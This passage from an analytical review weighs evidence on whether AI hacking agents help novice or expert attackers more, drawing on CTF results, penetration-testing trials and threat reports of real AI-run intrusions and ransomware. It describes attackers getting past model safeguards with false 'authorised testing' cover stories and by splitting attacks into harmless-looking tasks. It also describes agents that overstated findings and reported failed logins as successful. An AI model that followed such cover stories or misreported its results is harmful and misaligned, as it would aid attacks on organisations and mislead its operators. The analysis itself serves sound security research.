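Hack The Box also reports that AI teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. These averages include only the teams that solved at least one challenge (87 of the 120 AI teams and 441 of the 958 human-only teams). Counting the other teams as 0% lowers the averages to 19.6% and 7.4% and raises the ratio to about 2.7.

The rest of the difference arises because Hack The Box got 3.2 by calculating a ratio for each challenge and then averaging the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve two challenges 80% and 10% of the time, and human-only teams solve them 40% and 2% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. But the AI teams' average solve rate is 45% and the human-only teams' is 21%, a ratio of about 2.1. A challenge that few teams solve can therefore have a large effect on the headline figure.

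The average across teams does not measure the uplift from AI, whether or not it includes teams that solved nothing. Excluding those teams can hide a benefit, because a weak team that solves its first challenge with AI enters the average and lowers it. Including them counts people who looked at one challenge and lost interest, and the human-only event may have attracted more of those people.

#### The levelling depends on the scale

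The ratio falls partly because a team that solves half of the challenges without AI can at most double its solve rate.

The trend probably reverses when measured in percentage points. Across all teams, the gap between 19.6% and 7.4% is about 12 points. Among the top 5%, a ratio of 1.69 means a larger gap if the human-only teams solved more than about 18% of the challenges, or six to seven of the 36. They almost certainly did, since human-only teams that solved at least one challenge averaged 16%. This calculation is rough because Hack The Box averaged ratios, but it suggests that solve rates and speeds could both be read as amplification.

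#### Why neither trend shows who gains

Teams chose which event to enter. Entrants in the AI event had to connect an agent to the competition's systems, which takes some technical skill, and the top three teams won $50,000 in AI credits. 0ca, who finished fifth, had already built software for running hacking agents (*Neurogrid CTF*, 2025). If the AI event attracted more engineers and the human-only event more casual players, AI teams would have done better on average even if AI gave them no help.

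Hack The Box then sorted the teams by their final ranking. An AI team's rank already includes whatever the AI contributed, so it can't be used to measure the operator's skill. The rank also depends on how much the team spends on models. To save money, 0ca began with a free model, which solved eight challenges, and switched to more powerful ones only later, a decision 0ca regretted. Comparing the top 5% of each group means comparing teams of equal rank, which can make AI appear to help the wrong people, as the earlier four-person example showed. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, it compared about six AI teams with 48 human-only ones.

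The speed comparison also uses median times among only the teams that solved each challenge, so AI may have changed which teams it includes. AI teams could also work on many challenges at once. 0ca used six machines in parallel and later wished for one per challenge. If Hack The Box measured times from the start of the event, running more agents would make a team look faster even if each agent worked no faster.

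The speed advantage of AI teams also depends on how it is calculated. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all teams with a success, but they were 43% faster by Hack The Box's medians. A few very slow AI teams could explain the difference, because they would raise the average without changing the median much. Hack The Box's press release says that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. This resembles the behavior of the novices in Tang and colleagues' logs, but these teams may have had weaker agents rather than less skilled operators.

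Some operators on the AI teams did very little to direct their agents, and others may have done a lot. 0ca mostly started agents and encouraged them to try something else when they gave up, but solved five challenges by working interactively with an agent.

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box treats this as a sign that elite humans still lead. But there were eight times as many human-only teams, so one of them would have come first about 89% of the time even if the two groups had been equally good. The three challenges that no AI team solved are better evidence of a limit on what those teams and their agents could do in 2025.

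### Strong teams choose AI

At a later Hack The Box competition in 2026, teams could register accounts for their agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) and 33 of the top 100 had at least one agent account. Only 21% of the teams ranked 26th to 100th had one. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* adds that agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, although people may also have used AI through their own accounts.

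The agents may have helped some of these teams reach the top 25, but strong teams may also be quicker to adopt agents.

In CSAW's standard track, 17 teams that worked with chatbots solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined agents with human guidance averaged 7.7. But teams chose their own approach, and the organisers gave bonus points for agent systems. Xi and colleagues warn that teams with more security experience and engineering ability probably chose more autonomy. The averages also leave out 16 active teams that had no valid solution to submit.

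CSAW also ran separate tracks for beginners and experts, but these can't show how the benefit of AI changes with skill. Beginners had five weeks, received teaching, and worked on five challenges that the organisers knew an AI model could solve. Experts had three months and 50 challenges, and only two teams took part.

### Comparing years instead of teams

Comparing the same competition before and after AI improved avoids the problem of teams choosing whether to use it. Kearns and colleagues found that picoCTF entrants solved more than 18% of the hard challenges in 2026, compared with 5% to 7% in earlier years. Teams ranked 6th to 50th solved 81% of them in 2025 and all of them in 2026. The success rate roughly tripled across the whole field but rose by less than a quarter among these strong teams. In percentage points, the strong teams gained more, about 19 compared with about 12 for the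 field, and they couldn't have gained any more because they had reached 100%.

These groups again depend on final rank, but researchers can identify first-time entrants without looking at results. Nearly half of the active first-time entrants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. This is fairly good evidence that newcomers can now do more. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most likely reason and argue against easier challenges or leaked answers as explanations. But they didn't measure AI use, and first-time entrants in 2026 may differ from those in 2021. There is also no group of experts, identified in advance, whose gains could be compared with the newcomers'.

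Organisers could get much better evidence without changing their challenges. UMass CTF's *UMassCTF 2026* (2026) describes a competition that set the same challenges in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one, which the organisers created in response to the spread of AI. Teams picked their own division. If some had agreed to take a short test without AI and then be randomly assigned to a division, the organisers could have directly compared how much AI helped weak and strong teams.

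## Tests of hacking agents given little or no skilled direction

Someone with no hacking skill can give an agent a goal and leave it alone. They should then succeed as often as the agent does by itself, so tests without a skilled operator give a rough minimum for what a novice could achieve with the agent. If an agent compromises a practice network in 70% of its runs and a novice could never do so unaided, the novice's uplift is 70 percentage points, provided they don't interfere.

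These tests can't show what an expert would add. Suppose an expert breaks into the same network 20% of the time without AI. If the expert succeeds 71% of the time with the agent, the expert's uplift is 51 points and AI narrows the gap with the novice. At 99%, the uplift is 79 points and AI widens the gap.

Even tests with the least skilled direction only roughly show what an agent can do without any, because a skilled person has usually picked the target, chosen the model, set up its tools and written its instructions before the run begins.

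### RAND's challenges again, without the participants

Almost no participants in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues completed the harder challenges. In June 2026 RAND reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only to work around processes that had hung.

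RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but no novices took part. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution and could recognise a hung process. A novice who sees no output might wait for hours or stop a run that was going well. One model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money and made some runs easier than a fresh attempt would have been.

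If the agent does succeed for everyone, its effect on the skill gap depends on the challenge. On the harder challenges, novices and technical participants would gain about the same amount, nearly 100 percentage points, but novices would gain more than any expert who could already solve them. On the easiest chain, novices would gain more than technical participants if fewer novices could complete it unaided.

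RAND compared older models used as chatbots with newer models used as agents, so its comparison can't show how much of any difference in success came from each change. In a hypothetical rise from 5% to 100%, the older models might have reached 90% as agents, in which case the switch from chatbot to agent would explain most of the rise. But if the newer models could have reached 90% as chatbots, the better models would explain most of it. The distinction matters for novices, who may be unable to carry out a chatbot's advice.

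### The same models as chatbots and as agents

The university competition that Tang and colleagues studied comes closer to separating the two changes. Participants could consult three Claude models through a chatbot. The researchers also tested four agents that used those models to attempt the same 17 challenges without human help. The best combination, a commercial security agent with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points and would have come second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600 and would have come third.

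Most teams therefore got less out of these models than the models could achieve by running their own commands. But second place was the best result from the 12 combinations the researchers tried, and the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
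| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the best agent solved nine more challenges than the weakest, but with Haiku 3.5 it solved only two more. Similarly, the commercial agent solved nine more challenges with Sonnet than with Haiku, while the Cybench agent solved two more. A strong model and good agent software each achieved little without the other, so both probably contributed to RAND's result.

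A novice who picked the wrong combination would have solved one challenge instead of 12. But choosing well didn't require much knowledge of hacking. The two weaker agents were built for CTF exercises and gave the model a restricted set of tools, whereas Claude Code, a popular programming product, could install whatever it needed. A novice who bought the popular product and used it with Sonnet 4.5 would have done nearly as well as the best agent.

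On average, the agents did worse than human teams only in reverse engineering, where they solved about 17% of the challenges and the teams solved 27%. The agents' average includes many weak combinations, and the two best combinations each solved two of the three challenges. The commercial agent later solved two more challenges with its developers' help, which raised its success rate from 71% to 82% and its score to 5,700, enough for first place.

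### An agent against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals, each paid a flat $2,000, searched the same network for weaknesses for up to ten hours. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

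The scores combined the technical difficulty of each finding with its seriousness. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals, and nine of its 11 findings were valid. Its high rank didn't depend on the scoring formula, since it would have come second on seriousness alone and third on either difficulty alone or the number of valid findings.

The paper's abstract compares the $18 hourly cost of some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version, which used GPT-5 throughout, beat only five of the ten professionals, and six of its 11 findings were valid. The version that came second used several companies' models and cost $59 an hour.

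The agent software also affected results. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex and none when it ran in an agent called CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS met no refusals with the same Claude model. A novice's result could therefore depend heavily on work that skilled developers had already done. Lin and colleagues have released ARTEMIS publicly, so novices can now benefit from it without having the developers' skills.

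#### What a skilled operator could have added

Lin and colleagues picked four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then had the $18 version look for each one with five levels of hint, allowing one try of up to two hours per level. It found the weakness in 7 of 12 tries with the three strongest levels of hint and in 1 of 8 with the two weakest. They conclude that the agent mainly struggled to recognise what to look for, and could usually exploit a weakness once it recognised one.

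An expert might supply that kind of recognition, but these results probably overstate how many failures an expert could turn into successes. The people who wrote the hints knew the answers, while an expert directing the agent would sometimes send it after a weakness that didn't exist.

ARTEMIS also tended to report a minor weakness and move on. On one system it missed a serious problem that eight of the ten professionals had found. It sometimes reported failed logins as successful, and a novice might believe those reports. People made different mistakes. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. ARTEMIS could start a sub-agent as soon as it noticed something, and ran up to eight at once.

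The network was not a hard target for experts, since every professional found at least one weakness that gave them control of a system. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. With ten people, the study was too small for meaningful significance tests. No professional worked with ARTEMIS, so the study shows that an agent can compete with experts but does not test whether experts gain from using one.

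### A hardened network with nobody defending it

According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. The systems lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. That finding was soon outdated. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

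The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on it, working with the security firm SpecterOps. Three OpenAI models attempted it without human help:

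| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and that estimate applies only to this network. The GPT-6 Astra figure leaves out unfinished runs, so it overstates the model's performance if those runs stopped because they were going badly.

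Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. An expert might once have had to do these things to rescue a stalled run. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely failed on Zero Energy, so even a highly skilled operator could have improved its speed or cost but hardly its success rate.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public can't expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The head start could matter a lot if it removed one of the hardest steps.

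The same models can do much worse on real software and hardware in which nobody has planted weaknesses. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges of this kind, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. If an expert helped it solve a quarter of the hard challenges it failed, its success rate on hard challenges would rise from 39% to 54%. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved only 17% of the hard challenges, so the number of failures left for an expert to fix is falling quickly, but it is still large.

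### When a novice interferes

A novice can expect to match the result an agent gets alone only if they don't intervene. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using language models often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%.

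In the simple model of an operator and an agent, these gaps imply that novices lost at least about 49% of the best model's right answers on the first test and 30% on the second, even if they never corrected a wrong one. Both figures are higher than the 20% assumed for novices in the theoretical example. Some of the loss may have come from consulting a weaker model, however, since participants couldn't know which one was best.

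Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The clearest exception to the general pattern was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found the questions online, which may explain part of the novices' advantage.

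This problem is probably smaller with hacking agents. A person using a chatbot has to ask the right question and copy down the answer to get any result, while an agent left alone still produces its own. But during a 15-hour run, a nervous operator has many chances to stop the agent or redirect it towards a worse idea.

Researchers could measure the effect of operator skill by running the same agent against the same targets alone, with novices and with experts. Comparing each group's results with the agent-alone runs would show whether the people helped or hurt. Detecting an improvement in success rate from 40% to 60% would take about 95 runs in each group, far more than any of these studies had.

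### Does the operator's skill still matter?

There is now a serious case that operator skill matters little. RAND's agent needed no hacking knowledge in its prompts, and two models broke into a hardened network without any help. A typical run cost $168, so many novices could afford several attempts. Constantin reports that the AI Security Institute's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can reach that level by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. If a general goal is enough, a novice can provide one as easily as an expert.

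This argument is strong for practice targets that don't change or respond to the attack. For real attacks, it depends on several abilities that these tests barely cover, and agents could be better or worse than people at them.

#### Choosing a target

Researchers normally give the agent a target they know is worth attacking, whereas a real attacker has to find one. In late 2025, agents from three companies solved nine of ten web challenges based on real incidents, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. But Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* contrasts the agents' high proficiency on directed tasks with their results in a more realistic setting with less direction. Those models are now old, and newer ones may search much better. Even if an agent finds ways into many companies, the operator still has to decide which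 are worth the risk.

#### Defenders and stealth

A successful run on Zero Energy counts the same whether or not it would have been detected. Adding active defenders, as RAND recommends, could change who gains most from AI agents.

Suppose an agent needs 15.4 hours and always succeeds unless defenders stop it. Without it, a novice would never succeed and an expert would succeed 20% of the time. With no defenders, the agent adds 100 percentage points to the novice's success rate and 80 to the expert's. Now suppose defenders have a 5% chance of catching the novice's agent in each hour, but only a 2% chance of catching the expert's, because the expert tells it which actions would attract attention. The novice then succeeds 45% of the time and the expert 73%. If the expert's unaided success rate stays at 20%, the novice gains 45 points and the expert 53, so the agent amplifies the skill gap instead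 of levelling it.

These detection rates are invented, and a future agent might avoid detection without anyone telling it how. Faster agents would also reduce the expert's advantage. For example, a 5.3-hour run at the novice's detection rate would succeed 76% of the time.

#### Recovering from failure

The models repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, which suggests that they now recover from technical failures much better than earlier agents did. But in a real attack, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, so an operator also has to judge whether to continue, change the plan or withdraw. None of these tests measured that judgement, so they can't show whether novices could safely rely on an agent for it.

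#### Getting an unrestricted model

The Zero Energy results also assume that the operator has a model without safeguards. If experts can get past a public model's restrictions and novices can't, the most autonomous agent could still help experts more. An expert's success rate might rise from 20% to 95% with a working agent, while a novice's stays near zero because the model keeps refusing. But this advantage could disappear quickly if someone sells or publishes a way around the restrictions, since using it may take much less skill than finding it.

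## Reports on real attackers of different skill

Unlike trials, reports on real attackers cover the attackers' motives, their choice of victims and the defenders, but nobody tested the attackers' skill beforehand or randomly assigned which of them got AI.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) provide an early baseline in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which analyses Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. In March 2025 they concluded that AI was giving attackers speed, scale and throughput rather than enabling disruptive change. That conclusion rested partly on tests of an early Gemini 2.0 model, which solved 12 of 50 hacking challenges, so it is weak evidence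 about current agents.

### A skilled group that kept a few decisions

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and breached a handful. Claude Code, the AI agent the group used, did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

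People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At those rates, one person could oversee 6 to 120 runs at once. This is the gain that theory predicts for experts who supervise many agents, although the calculation leaves out the time the group spent building the system.

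The agent often overstated what it had found. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic doesn't say how many false results the attackers caught.

The group mostly used freely available hacking tools. Its own software connected these tools to the agent and split each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks like this. That may be true, but the attackers in this case were well resourced and professionally organised. The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work the agent did, not how much of the success it caused. For example, if the operator chooses a worthless target, all the agent's later work is wasted.

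### An attacker who moved on to easier targets

In early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, by Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, rates this person or small group as having low to medium skill. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices reachable from the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls' software.

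The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and generate commands. In one case, they gave an AI service a map of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. AWS found the AI's commands technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker couldn't work out why an attack had failed or invent another approach. In their notes, they recorded repeated failures against systems that the owners had updated or closed off.

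When the attacker met stronger defences, they moved on to another victim. They took complete sets of account credentials from several organisations this way. They also targeted backup systems, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

A trial can easily miss this kind of success because researchers usually assign the targets. Suppose a novice with AI can break into 2% of organisations and has time to try 1,000, so they breach about 20. If a trial gives the same person one well-defended network, they will almost certainly fail with or without AI, and the trial will record no uplift. A spy who needs documents from a particular ministry can't switch targets as easily, so the skill to overcome good defences matters more.

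The 600 firewalls and the spying group's handful of breaches are therefore a poor way to compare the two attackers' success. AWS doesn't report how many firewalls the attacker tried, and getting into a neglected device is much easier than stealing secrets from a government agency.

### Whose mistakes were they?

In late June 2026 an attacker used an exposed server to reach a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026), who leads threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, describes this as the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning an agent carried out the whole extortion attack.

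Sysdig inferred the agent's role from the commands it captured. They contained the running explanations AI models tend to write, and some commands made sense only if the attacker had understood text planted on the target. After one failed login, a specific and correct fix followed within 31 seconds. The firewall attacker could not make this kind of fix, so agents may now supply a skill that less capable operators lacked only months earlier.

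In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark explains that a person still set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. The agent logged in to the database with a password that Sysdig never saw it steal. Someone had probably obtained the password earlier, and that may have been one of the hardest steps.

The agent also failed to save the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. It is also a working address, and Clark can't tell whether the operator controlled it or the AI model made it up.

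Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks these mistakes point to an unskilled operator. This is plausible, but an expert who didn't supervise the agent could have left the same evidence. The mistakes show only that nobody corrected the agent's work in time. A CTF exercise might still have counted the attack as a success because the agent got in and reached its target, but losing the key is a failure for a criminal who wants to be paid repeatedly.

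By 20 July the operator had returned with better tools. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the new ransomware protected its keys properly, so the operator could unlock a victim's files after payment. Clark links the two attacks mainly through the contact address in the ransom notes. The operator may have learned from the first attempt, bought the new ransomware, found a skilled partner or used AI more carefully. Whatever the reason, a skill rating based on the first attack was out of date within a month.

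Clark claims in the first report that anyone who can afford to run an agent can now run ransomware, whatever their skill. The case doesn't establish this, because nobody knows how skilled the operator was, what instructions the agent had or how the operator got the password.

### Heavy use of AI doesn't prove low skill

Investigators often infer that attackers lack skill from their dependence on AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a person in Britain who sold ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix technical problems without Claude. If so, AI let someone supply other criminals with a product they couldn't have made without it.

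The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Another attacker, apparently working for Chinese interests, had broad technical expertise and used Claude in nearly every stage of a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese organisations. Skilled people evidently delegate work they could do themselves, so a request for code can't show whether someone couldn't write it or only wanted to save time. Questions about basic ideas and repeated failures to spot obvious errors are better evidence of low skill.

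A sophisticated attack isn't good evidence of a skilled attacker either. In another case from the report, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, but the agent made many of the decisions, including how to enter networks and which data to take. The operator did give the agent a file of preferred methods, which suggests that they knew something about hacking, unless they copied its contents or had an AI system write them.

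### The cases companies choose to publish

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, goes further and declares that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and include very different operators:

| Operator | Evidence about skill | Scale | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Methods matched those of a known state-linked group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Refined the instructions that ran the agents |
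| Chinese-speaking group | Two members were computing undergraduates, one with an internship at a security company | About 50 organisations targeted | Developed tools and took part in some intrusions |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Often may not have understood the networks they entered | One breach exposed data from about 200 of a company's customers | Set general goals and left the details to agents |
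| French-speaking political hacker | Worked alone | 42 organisations targeted and at least 14 entered | Directed the agents and published stolen data |

The undergraduates weren't beginners, as one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The political hacker built an elaborate set of tools with Claude and exploited a previously undocumented flaw, but Anthropic gives no evidence of what this person could do without Claude. The ShinyHunters affiliates are the closest example of an agent replacing domain skill, because they could steal data from networks they didn't understand, though they may have known a lot about choosing victims and selling data.

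Across these cases, people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious breaches came from operations where a person directed every step. More autonomy lets one operator attack more victims, but it doesn't necessarily make each attack more damaging.

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report can't show how often novices succeed. Suppose 1,000 novices and 20 experts use agents, and 1% of the novices and half of the experts carry out an impressive attack. A report on the successes would describe ten novices and ten experts, even though each expert was 50 times as likely to succeed.

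These cases do give some evidence about who can get an AI model to help. The spying group told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing, and the August 2025 extortionist used a similar cover story. Telling such a story takes little hacking skill, which weakens the argument that only experts can get a working agent. The political hacker ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen account keys and so paid nothing for access. However, Anthropic found no hacking cases that involved its stronger Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. Those safeguards may have kept out both experts and novices, or some attackers may have gone unnoticed.

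Google's reports suggest that attackers in general are using AI more, but they don't show which skill level gains most. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing a shift towards industrial-scale use. Larsen, a member of the group, adds in a summary, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, that a criminal had used an exploit, which the group believes AI helped to develop, for a previously unknown flaw. Finding such flaws has traditionally taken rare skill, but the criminal may already have had that skill, in which case AI only saved time.

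### Skill and risk across 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues scored the risk posed by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score, from 0 to 100, was the sum of ratings for the attacker, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential damage. After they removed technical skill from the score, the remainder had a correlation of only 0.28 with skill, so differences in rated skill accounted for about 8% of its variation.

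Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who get the most uplift aren't necessarily the most skilled. That is plausible, but the risk score doesn't measure uplift. If AI contributed more to novices' attacks while experts did more damage, the two patterns could largely cancel out in the total score. Skill would then correlate weakly with the score even if it was strongly related to the AI's contribution.

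Noise also weakens the measured correlation. If the skill rating and the risk score each had a reliability of 0.6, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.47.

The choice of accounts could have a similar effect. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, and investigators may collect more detail when an attacker looks either skilled or dangerous. Suppose 100 accounts split like this:

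| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 40 | 10 |
| High skill | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between skill and risk is 0.6. If investigators leave out 30 of the 40 accounts with low skill and low risk, the correlation falls to 0.3, even though nothing about the attackers has changed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skill attackers using AI during live intrusions, not just to prepare for them. This is some of the better evidence that less skilled people are attempting more with AI. But the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and the risk scores don't measure how many of these attempts succeeded.

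### What would have happened without AI?

Investigators also miss many attackers. AWS could study the firewall attacker closely because that person had left attack plans and victims' data on a public server. More careful attackers leave less to study, so detailed reports may overrepresent careless ones. Novices who give up quickly are also easy to miss because they leave no victims, and their absence from reports makes AI look more useful to beginners than it is.

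AI developers mostly see people who use their own products. Anthropic can read what an attacker asked Claude to do but can't see work done with another company's model. No developer can watch someone run a downloaded model on a private computer. Google also learns from investigating break-ins, which can reveal attackers who used other models. But evidence from a victim's network may not show which AI system the attackers used, or whether they used one.

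Even a complete record of an attack would not show what the attacker could have done without AI. The firewall attacker might have breached no devices without it, or 300, since criminals were guessing weak passwords long before chatbots existed. AWS's informed opinion is that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team, but nobody observed the same attacker working without AI. The spying group might have breached the same organisations with more staff, in which case AI saved labour without raising its success rate.

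Investigators could get closer to an answer by following groups they knew before those groups adopted agents. They could compare each group's pace and success before and after adoption with those of similar groups that adopted agents later, as researchers did with software companies. But this would work mainly for experienced attackers. Someone whose first attack used an agent has no earlier record, so the comparison would leave out people who might not have attacked without AI.
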